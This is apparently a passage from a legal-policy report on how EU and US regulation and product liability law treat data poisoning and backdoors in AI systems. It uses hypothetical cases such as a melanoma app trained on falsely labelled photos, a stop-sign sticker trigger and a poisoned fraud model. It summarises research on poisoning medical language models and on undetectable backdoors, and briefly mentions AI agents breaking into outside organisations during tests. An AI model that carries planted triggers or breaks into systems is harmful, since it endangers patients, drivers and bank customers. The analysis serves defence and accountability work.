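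This approach has a weakness when models are retrained. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same. Retraining a model on new photographs fits that description, but it could introduce poisoned labels into an app that was clean when the agency first reviewed it. If such a change needs a new application, the manufacturer can largely refer back to its earlier security plan.

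The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks of AI, defines it as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data", and warns that attackers can embed backdoors during training. It suggests defending against these attacks by validating, authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, checking files with cryptographic hashes, and using adversarial training, which usually means training a model on deliberately misleading inputs.

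Some of these defences would do little to protect the melanoma app. A hash cannot reveal tampering that happened before the developer calculated it. The draft's minimum security tests are also poorly suited to this attack. One test feeds the software malformed input and the other has experts try to break into it, but a photograph of a mole beside a sticker is well-formed input and requires no break-in. Searching for anomalies is more promising, particularly if the search compares labels from different accounts.

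The FDA also recommends testing on independent data and reporting results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or pictures from different brands of camera. It does not list pictures with objects beside the mole, though such objects could come under its general reference to other factors that affect performance.

None of this is binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the document was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months. Manufacturers still have a practical reason to follow it. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. An applicant who can't answer them risks delay, even though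 no rule specifically requires those answers.

### A test with medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) investigated how much false text it would take to corrupt a medical chatbot. They altered the Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in the Pile concerned these topics, according to TechSpot.

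The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write convincing but false medical articles. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with these articles and trained models on the result. The models produced more misinformation about the chosen topics and more harmful answers about medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

Much smaller amounts still had an effect. In one experiment, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the study, as quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The attack needed 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at this level more than 7% of the model's answers contained wrong information, but models trained on clean text also make mistakes, so the 4.8%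 increase better measures the attack's effect.

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a model can answer most of them correctly while repeating a planted falsehood about something they don't cover. Adjusting the models' instructions and fine-tuning them afterwards did not repair the damage.

Accurate text about vaccines is common in training data, whereas the trigger phrase in Souly and colleagues' experiments was rare. The amount of false vaccine text an attacker needs may therefore grow with the size of the training data. Alber's team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would still cost less than $100.

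The team built a program that checks a chatbot's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital. That is a considerable improvement on benchmarks that gave no warning. The method works because a false statement about a drug contradicts the database. It would not help the melanoma patient, because no database records whether that patient's mole is cancerous.

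### Medical devices built on general-purpose models

The FDA has only begun to consider how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August, it announced a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), which is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. According to the law firm Katten, the paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Alber's results suggest that a poisoned model could pass the benchmarks, so detecting it would depend largely on how thorough the clinical confirmation was.

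Another idea in the paper is to let a model's developer voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model without sharing it with the device maker. This would help manufacturers that build on a model they cannot inspect. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the maker of a drug capsule telling the agency what the capsule contains. However, unlike a capsule maker, who knows the ingredients, a developer that collected trillions of tokens from the web may not know whether any of them were poisoned.

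Healthcare provider groups have lobbied for the agency to place responsibility for generative AI devices on the technology companies, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for poisoned training data, because clinics see only the device's answers. But clinics can notice when those answers turn out to be wrong, so the makers also depend on clinics' reports.

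### The melanoma app under the device rules

Suppose the app maker starts selling the app in the EU and the United States in early 2027. By then, it must have analysed security risks during development, set requirements for the developer and collected evidence that the app works. In the EU, a notified body must assess the app because a missed melanoma could seriously harm a patient. In the United States, the FDA must authorise it.

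Neither process guarantees that anyone will examine the labels. If the app maker uses the American 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on the market, the FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality rules before sale. An inspector might therefore first ask about supplier controls after patients had started using the app. The EU's notified body assesses the quality system before sale, but it could approve sensible written procedures without discovering that a contractor had abused them.

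EU rules require the maker of a diagnostic app to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health. The rules cover indirect harm, such as a delay in treatment because the app missed a patient's melanoma. In the United States, makers usually have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries, but only five days when urgent action is necessary to protect the public. Hospitals and many outpatient facilities there must also report, but ordinary doctors' offices need not.

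The device rules are stricter than the AI Act if the app maker discovers the false labels before anyone is hurt. In the EU, manufacturers must report a malfunction that might have led to serious harm, as well as any recall or correction intended to prevent such harm. American manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

In practice, the attack is hard to recognise. The app's instructions might state that it misses 5% of melanomas, so one missed case looks like an ordinary error.

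The reporting duties fall mainly on the app maker. The developer has a manufacturer's duties only if its model is itself a medical device, and the company that sold the labels has none.

### Financial companies and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data. They must also investigate outside technology suppliers before signing contracts with them, and the contracts must cover data integrity. If a supplier supports an important function, the financial company and its supervisor must have the right to inspect it. Suppliers that many financial companies depend on can come under direct European supervision.

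DORA can apply where the AI Act's main requirements do not. Suppose a bank buys a model that detects fraudulent payments, and a criminal has bribed one of the vendor's labellers to mark payments to a particular online shop as legitimate. The AI Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so Articles 10 and 15 would not normally apply. DORA would still require the bank to examine the vendor's security, although it does not mention data poisoning or specify how to check labels.

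It is less certain whether DORA covers a company that only sells training data. It defines technology services to include data services that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A weekly feed of labelled payments would fit this definition, but a file sold once probably would not. The bank can buy the same labels either way, so the distinction has little to do with the risk.

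Banks must send a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. If false labels remained on a vendor's computers, however, the bank could argue that nobody had compromised its own systems.

EU rules require banks to get permission for the models they use to calculate how much capital they need, and to check that the data is accurate, complete and suitable. Fraud models do not need this permission, and DORA does not require a supervisor to approve a model before a bank uses it.

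### American guidance on bank models

In April 2026 American regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

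Under the guidance, banks should critically assess the quality of their data, have independent experts challenge the model, and compare its results with what actually happened. These practices could expose a poisoned fraud model. Comparing results is particularly useful because customers will eventually dispute some of the payments to the criminal's shop, however the labeller marked them. Those disputes would give the bank evidence independent of the tampered data, but only after the fraud had cost someone money.

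The same principles apply to data, parameter values and complete models from vendors. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not disclose its code or data, but still expects a bank to understand the data behind the model and keep monitoring its performance. A bank could test the fraud model on its own past payments without seeing the vendor's labels, but the test would reveal the attack only if some of those payments went to the criminal's shop.

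The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must decide for itself how to control them. The guidance covers the fraud model but not a chatbot built on a language model, even though the chatbot may have been trained on web pages that anyone could edit.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. A separate federal rule requires banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer security incident has seriously disrupted their operations or is reasonably likely to do so.

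New York's Department of Financial Services addressed AI more directly in an October 2024 letter to financial companies. The letter explains how the state's binding cybersecurity rules apply to AI, without creating new duties. It covers deception with AI-generated voices and videos, AI-assisted hacking, theft of personal information, and weaknesses at suppliers. It also warns that gathering data for AI often involves outside companies, each of which can introduce vulnerabilities, but data poisoning is not one of its main topics.

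The state's binding rule on suppliers applies to companies that can access a financial company's confidential information. It would cover a contractor that received a bank's payment records to label them, but not a company that sold the bank a finished dataset without seeing any of the bank's records. This scope makes sense for preventing leaks, but it can miss poisoned data, which passes from the supplier to the bank.

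### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity rules for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and some other countries. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority must first certify the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity and then approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The regulation is especially important because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles.

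The management system must cover development as well as production and use. The manufacturer must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and must identify the risks they create for each vehicle type. If a supplier trains the software that recognises road signs, the authority can ask how the manufacturer checked that supplier's security.

An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider. They include misuse of company servers by staff, corrupted software updates and tampering with data in the vehicle, but not tampering with training data. The closest entry concerns supplied hardware or software that someone has designed to make an attack possible. Suppose a labeller marked photographs of stop signs as speed limit signs whenever the sign had a yellow sticker on it, and a supplier's camera system was trained on them. Anyone could then make a car with that system ignore a stop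 sign by putting a yellow sticker on it. The entry arguably covers this system, although the supplier did not know about the backdoor and its code had no faults.

The manufacturer would gain little by arguing that the entry does not apply, because it must also assess any other relevant risk. The regulation therefore covers work done before the vehicle is built, but it leaves the manufacturer to recognise that training data is part of that work.

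Manufacturers must report their monitoring results, including new attacks, at least once a year, and sooner if necessary. An authority that finds the response inadequate can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

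### How the sectors compare

| | Do the rules name data poisoning? | Must the company check suppliers? | Does approval come before sale or use? | Must the company report incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, EU | No | Yes | Yes, for most diagnostic software | Yes, within 15 days at most |
| Medical devices, US | Only in the FDA's draft guidance | Yes, under the quality rules | Yes, for most diagnostic software | Yes, usually within 30 days |
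| Finance, EU | No | Yes, but perhaps not the seller of a single dataset | Generally no, except for models that determine capital | Yes, with a first notice of a major incident within 24 hours |
| Finance, US | No | The federal model guidance recommends it; New York requires it for suppliers with access to confidential information | Generally no | Yes, within 36 hours under the federal rule |
| Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 155 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least once a year and sooner if necessary |

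Approval before sale offers the best chance to stop a poisoned product, but the regulator can examine only the version it receives. A bank can retrain its fraud model on new labels every night without seeking approval. Medical device makers face more control over later changes, but the FDA can approve a plan for updates in advance, and a manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new authorisation for each update. A plan that covers retraining should therefore specify how the manufacturer will check new labels, since the agency may not see them before the update reaches patients.

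## When a poisoned system injures someone in the EU, who has to pay?

A regulator can order the melanoma app off the market, but that does not compensate the patient whose cancer it missed for treatment and lost income. In the EU, the patient's best claim is against the app maker under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Liability is strict, so the patient does not have to show that the maker was careless. The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although rules on disclosure and presumptions give some help.

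The Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date in May because the original text was off by one day. Each EU country has to write the Directive into national law, and Germany has done so. Suppose the app maker sells the app to a German clinic in early 2027, the clinic sends the patient home that summer, and nobody has found the attacker.

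### Is the app a product?

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. Recital 13 names AI systems and treats software the same way whether it runs on the user's device or on a distant server. A company that avoids the Cyber Resilience Act by offering its program only through a website can therefore still be liable for injuries the program causes.

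The app maker might argue that the word "harmless" on a screen is only information, which recital 13 excludes, as it does the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian newspaper reader who had followed a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the app produces each answer by running software on the patient's own photograph, and the recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". If such answers were mere information, hardly any diagnostic software would come under the Directive.

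A free app is also a product if a company supplies it in the course of business. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free model into its app and the model contains a backdoor, the company is liable, not the volunteer.

### Which harm counts?

Only people can claim compensation, not companies. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. The other patients the app examined may be badly frightened when they learn about the false labels, but fear alone does not entitle them to compensation.

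The melanoma patient's cancer spread during the delay, which counts as a personal injury. Suppose the delay cost €80,000 in extra treatment and €250,000 in lost income, and a German court would award €70,000 for pain and suffering. The Directive covers all €400,000, although national law decides whether and how to compensate pain and suffering. A health insurer that paid for the treatment can take over that part of the claim.

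National law can no longer cap total liability. Germany's old rules set a limit of €85 million, according to *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026). Claims of €400,000 each from 213 patients would have exceeded it. Software could realistically injure that many people, because every copy of the app has the same backdoor.

The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. It also excludes discrimination and privacy breaches that cause no other damage. A candidate who loses a job because a poisoned program ranked someone else's CV first has no claim under it. Neither does a bank customer whose money went to a criminal's shop because a poisoned fraud model let the payment through. If a poisoned camera system makes a car ignore a stop sign, an injured passenger can claim, but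 the owner cannot recover the car's value because the Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. Other national laws may help these people.

### What makes the app defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances and asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what this patient hoped for.

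Nurses put stickers beside moles for scale, so photographing a mole with a sticker beside it is a reasonably foreseeable use of the app. The app maker would point out that its instructions state that the app misses 5% of melanomas. That is a fair answer to a chance error, but the average does not disclose that the app misses every melanoma with a blue sticker beside it. A general warning that the app can be wrong would not help much either, because Recital 31 prevents manufacturers from avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A specific instruction to remove stickers before taking the photograph would carry more weight, though the court would then have to consider whether the app maker should have foreseen that busy nurses would forget.

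Article 7 also addresses products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms. Failure to fulfil that purpose counts towards finding the product defective. An app meant to catch cancer in time is arguably such a product.

The court must take safety requirements into account, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. In 2027 these include the secure development required by the Medical Devices Regulation, but not Article 15 of the AI Act, which will not bind the app maker until August 2028. Once it does, the app may be defective simply because its maker took none of the required measures against data poisoning, since Article 7 covers the safety that the law requires as well as what people expect. A product that complies may still be defective, because the public may be entitled to more safety than regulators require.

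If the app maker recalls the app, the court may take that into account, but the recall does not create a presumption that the app was defective. Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective either. An app maker that finds the false labels can therefore retrain its model without conceding the patient's case.

One patient's successful claim could help others, because under recital 30 a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital mainly concerns high-risk products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Its reasoning suits software well, because all copies of one version have identical parameters.

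### Whom can the patient sue?

Under Article 8, the app maker is liable as the manufacturer of the product, and the manufacturer of a defective component is liable too. A component is any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service built into or connected with a product. The developer's model is software that the app maker chose to build in, and it made the app defective, so the patient can also sue the developer.

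| Who | Position under the Directive | Liable to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Manufacturer of the app | Yes |
| Developer | Manufacturer of a component | Yes, unless it proves that the defect is due to the app maker's design or instructions |
| Data supplier | Uncertain, because it is disputed whether training data is a component | Uncertain |
| Importer or EU representative | Stands in if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Yes, alongside the manufacturer |
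| Reseller | Distributor | Only if no liable company in the EU is identifiable and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request |
| Clinic | User | Not under the Directive, unless it built the app or substantially modified it |

If the app maker had instructed the developer to train the model on this supplier's images, the developer could invoke its exception by arguing that the defect was due to those instructions.

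The clinic may still be liable under national law. A faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery in a French hospital, and in 2011 the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not govern a hospital that merely used someone else's defective product, and that France could make the hospital pay even if it was not at fault. The new Directive also leaves such national rules in place. In a country without strict liability for hospitals, the patient would usually have to show that the clinic was careless, for example because it relied on the app when the mole looked obviously suspicious.

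A clinic that retrains the app on its own patients' photographs without the app maker's approval takes a bigger risk. If the retraining is a substantial modification and the clinic then puts the app into service, the clinic counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product it did not change. This is often straightforward with a mechanical product, as when a clinic replaces a machine's motor and can show that the brakes failed. But retraining can adjust parameters throughout the model, so the clinic would struggle to identify any part it had not changed, even though the backdoor came from the original 100,000 images.

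If two or more companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full €400,000 from the app maker, the developer or a combination of the two, but no more than that in total. If the app maker has gone bankrupt, the developer must pay everything. The companies settle between themselves how to divide the cost afterwards. If none of them can pay, the country may use a compensation fund, but the Directive does not require it to have one. A clause in the app's terms that excludes liability has no effect against the patient.

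### Does the attacker's guilt reduce what the companies owe?

Under Article 13, the app maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the attacker is far more to blame. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed." Even a judge who considered the attacker 90% responsible would have to order the app maker to pay the full €400,000, not €40,000. The app maker can try to recover the money from the attacker, but it bears the loss if it never finds them.

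Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The rule also covers people who meant no harm, such as the nurse who applied the sticker or a doctor at the clinic who should have examined the mole more closely. In the car example, a vandal who puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign contributes to the crash, but the car maker still owes the injured passenger the full amount.

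The court could, however, reduce or refuse the award because of the patient's own carelessness, for example if the clinic had told the patient to come back in three months and the patient stayed away for a year. Recital 55 also mentions people who negligently fail to install an update that would have prevented the damage. That might apply to someone who used a version of the app at home, but the patient was not responsible for the clinic's software.

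### Is a stranger's crime a defect?

Article 13 applies only if the product was defective, and the app maker could contest that. It would argue that strict liability makes manufacturers pay for the risks of their own production, which they can control and insure against, and that sabotage is a different kind of risk. People don't call a train defective because a bomb can derail it, and the public does not expect any product to withstand every criminal. The app maker would conclude that it designed a sound product and a stranger ruined it, so the patient should sue the stranger.

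This is unconvincing when the poisoning happened before the sale. If a rival bribes a worker at a jam factory to put broken glass in the jars, a customer who bites on the glass can claim from the factory, because people are entitled to expect jam without glass in it, whoever put it there. The melanoma app, like the jam, was already dangerous when it went on sale, whereas the train was safe until the bomb went off.

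Article 11's list of defences supports this conclusion because it doesn't include a third party's crime. The nearest defence is for a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market. Under Recital 49, this covers cases where someone else removed the product from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, for example by stealing it. The legislature therefore considered other people's wrongdoing and excused manufacturers for only one form of it. EU countries cannot add a broader defence, because Article 3 forbids them to depart from the Directive except where it allows them to.

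The train comparison works better for attacks after the sale. An attacker can make an image classifier misread a photograph by adding noise too faint for a person to see. If a criminal did this to the patient's picture on the clinic's computer, the app itself would be unaltered. The court would have to decide whether the app's weakness to such noise made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. According to Recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective, for example if the product does not meet cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. But nobody knows how to make image models immune to such noise, and Article 13 does not make manufacturers liable for all hacking. An app that met every requirement might not be defective merely because an exceptional attack succeeded.

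A backdoor with a very unusual trigger is a harder case. A blue sticker might appear in ordinary use, but no clinic will produce a secret pattern of forty coloured dots by accident, so the app would be safe until the attacker used the pattern. The patient could argue that people are entitled to a medical device without a hidden switch that lets a stranger control the diagnosis. If that argument succeeded, the flaw, unlike the faint noise, would have been in the app when it was sold, and Article 13 would stop the app maker from relying on the attacker's later act.

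### What if the app became dangerous after the sale?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it marketed the product. This does not help the app maker in the main case, because the attacker changed the labels before the developer trained the model.

Suppose instead that the app was clean when the clinic bought it. Doctors mark its answers as right or wrong, and the app maker retrains the model on those marks each month. In 2028 someone uses a stolen clinic account to submit false marks, and the app starts to miss melanomas beside blue stickers. This defect arose after the sale, but Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. The app maker chose to retrain the model on this feedback and sent the result to the clinics, so it remains liable.

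The app maker's liability is less clear if an intruder gets into the clinic's computer and alters the model there. The app maker neither supplied nor approved the change, but the patient could argue that, under Article 4, a manufacturer controls a product as long as it can supply updates for it. A literal reading would make manufacturers liable for almost any harmful change to a connected product. Recital 50 suggests a narrower rule, under which the manufacturer must have supplied the defective software or consented to its supply. That seems more sensible for an intrusion the app maker could not have prevented. If the intruder got in through a weakness in the app that the app maker had neglected to fix, the app maker would be liable anyway, because the defence is also unavailable when the defect is a lack of updates necessary for safety.

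If the app maker issues a corrected version and the clinic fails to install it, the maker is not liable for a lack of updates. But this would not protect the maker from liability in the main case, because the app was already defective when the clinic bought it.

The app maker also cannot use the notified body's approval as a defence. Article 11 excuses a defect caused by complying with legal requirements, but this defect came from labelling melanomas "harmless", which no law required.

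### What if nobody could have found the backdoor?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered when it marketed the product or while the product was within its control.

The Court of Justice interpreted a nearly identical rule in 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). The Commission thought that British law wrongly allowed producers to rely on what their industry normally did. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the directive. But it explained that the defence is judged against the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice and whatever the producer itself knew. That knowledge must also have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro,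 who advised the court, said it would be unreasonable to expect a European producer to have read an article that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Recital 52 of the new Directive adopts the same standard.

The defence fails on the facts of the melanoma case because independent doctors could have relabelled a sample, and the developer could have compared the contractors' accounts or photographed the same moles with and without stickers. The app maker cannot say that the photo test was too obscure, because in 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues reported in *JAMA Dermatology* that ink marks beside harmless moles led a commercial skin cancer classifier to raise more false alarms.

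Some backdoors are much harder to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Suppose the app contained one. Does the defence apply if scientists knew that such backdoors exist but nobody could have found this one?

Courts have disagreed about similar cases. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a reusable mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured a child, apparently because of a hairline crack. The bottling company argued that no available inspection could find every such crack. The court rejected the defence because the danger was already known, and the defence does not cover a single faulty item that slips through production. In 2001 the High Court in London took a similar view of blood infected with hepatitis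 C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, so it did not matter that no test could identify the infected bags at the time. But in 1999 a court in Amsterdam accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation.

Under the German and English approach, the app maker would probably lose, because data poisoning is a known danger and a company that sells a product despite a known danger should pay if that danger causes harm. However, the German case involved one bad bottle among many good ones, whereas a backdoor is in every copy of the app and so looks more like a design fault, to which the defence can apply. The app maker could also point out that the Directive refers to discovering "the defectiveness", not to knowing about a type of risk.

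It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the danger. A reasonable standard is whether researchers had described this kind of attack specifically enough for a manufacturer to plan for it. If it were enough that everyone knows software can have faults, no software company could ever use the defence. If the company only had to show that it could not have found this exact backdoor, the defence would reward whoever bought models from the least trustworthy sources. Researchers have described backdoors planted through false labels specifically enough to meet the standard. The app maker can therefore choose a trustworthy supplier, keep checked copies of the labels, or refuse photographs that contain foreign objects, even if it has no test that finds every backdoor.

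The theorem would also help fewer defendants than it might seem. It concerns someone who controls the training, while the attacker in the melanoma case controlled only some labels, and it does not show that changing labels can produce an undetectable backdoor. If a backdoor really were undetectable, a claim might never succeed, because the patient would have trouble proving that the app contained one.

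New detection methods could weaken the defence over time, because it also depends on what was known while the product was within the manufacturer's control. For an app, that period usually lasts as long as the company can update it. If researchers publish a reliable test in 2029, an app maker that is still updating its app could find it hard to defend itself by showing that no such test was known in 2027.

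Under Article 18, countries may also keep or introduce exceptions to the defence, but new exceptions must be limited to specific types of product and justified in the public interest. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland excludes the defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A Finnish patient could therefore win even if the backdoor had been impossible to find.

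### Older apps and late countries

By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their laws, according to Lanphear and colleagues. They knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Sweden a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

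These delays matter because a directive binds countries, and a patient cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, the court would apply the old one and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the old wording allows. Michot and Kristensen expect French courts to do this, perhaps for a long time, since France took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive. A judge could probably read "product" broadly enough to include an app, but could not ignore a clear exclusion of software. A patient who lost for that reason might be able to claim compensation from the country for its delay.

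The 1985 directive still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026. If the clinic bought the app in November 2026, the patient would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and might have to fall back on negligence. It is not entirely clear when software counts as marketed. EU product law usually applies to each item separately, so a copy that a clinic buys in 2027 should come under the new rules even if the app launched in 2025. But copies of an app are identical, and some apps run only on the maker's servers, so a defendant could argue that the launch date determines which rules apply.

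Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a later change can also bring an older app under the new rules. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or continuous learning. A minor security fix would not qualify, but retraining might if it made the app more dangerous and changed its performance in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen. A poisoned update could meet both conditions, so the attack itself might bring an older app under the stricter law.

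The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and a company that could be liable. If the false labels come to light only in 2031, the three years will normally start then. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### The dispute over further liability rules

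In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. This could have helped the job candidate whose CV a poisoned program ranked too low, if national law allowed compensation for that loss. The directive would also have covered claims against professional users of AI, such as the clinic. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

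In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay for the damage, and she wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply, and does not need more regulation.

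*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of Parliament, including Axel Voss from Kokalari's political group, see gaps in the law.

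The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability law, because its fines go to public authorities and it gives injured people no right to compensation. But van Sparrentak's comparison leaves out how much the Product Liability Directive already does. From 9 December, the maker of a defective AI app will be strictly liable for injuries it causes, just like the maker of a defective charger. The Directive would help the victims in the autumn's main example much less. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim under the Directive, and a developer whose model was still in testing could argue that it had not yet put the product on the market.

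In cases of poisoned training data, new rules would most help people whose losses are purely financial, such as the job candidate and the bank customer. Bringing back the 2022 proposal would only partly help them, because they would still have to prove that someone was at fault.

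## Is the supplier of the data responsible too?

The attacker changed the melanoma labels through an account that the data supplier ran, so the patient may want to claim from the supplier as well as from the app maker and the developer. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the supplier's liability depends on whether a dataset is a component of the app or merely information. The Directive is too new for any court to have decided the point.

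Whether the supplier is liable matters most to the patient if the app maker and the developer are both bankrupt. It also matters to the supplier, because a contract can limit the supplier's liability to its customers but not to an injured person.

### Is a dataset only information?

The supplier would first rely on recital 13, which excludes information, including "the content of digital files", from product liability. Recital 16 adds that digital files as such are not products. A set of labelled photographs is a collection of digital files, and the problem is in their content. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) also concludes that data as such are not a product, although it gives an app that misses skin cancer as an example of a product.

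The supplier could also cite *VI v Krone*, in which a reader had left a horseradish poultice on for about three hours and, according to Courthouse News, wanted €4,400 from the newspaper. Mondaq reports that Austrian and German lawyers had disagreed about such claims. Some thought that strict liability covered only physical dangers, such as a book with a toxic cover, while others would have extended it to the content. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the newspaper because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The advice was about horseradish, not about how to use a newspaper, so it was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. The ruling protects authors and printers as well as publishers, but it does not rule out claims based on fault.

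*Krone* does not fit training data well, because the newspaper's reader could have doubted the advice, whereas training software adjusts a model's parameters to match whatever labels it receives. The European Law Institute makes a similar distinction for AI systems: *Krone* should protect a system's maker if the system merely displays somebody's faulty horseradish recipe, but not if it composes the recipe itself. This distinction helps the patient against the app maker, since the app produced the answer "harmless" itself, but it does not show that the supplier of the source material is liable too. The judgment's reasoning may also be open to challenge. *Product Liability for Information products*, a commentary in a European law journal, accepts the result but not every argument behind it.

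### Or is it a component?

The patient has to show that the dataset is a defective component, but not that it is a product in its own right. A component can be any intangible item or raw material. Recital 36 refers to cases "where the component itself is a product", which suggests that some components are not products. A dataset might therefore be a component even though information is not a product.

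The supplier can reply that it is arguably not a manufacturer, because the Directive defines a manufacturer as someone who develops, manufactures or produces a product, and the supplier makes only information. It can also reply that its photographs are not a component of the app, because a component must be integrated into the product or connected with it, and the app contains only the parameters that the developer obtained by training on the photographs.

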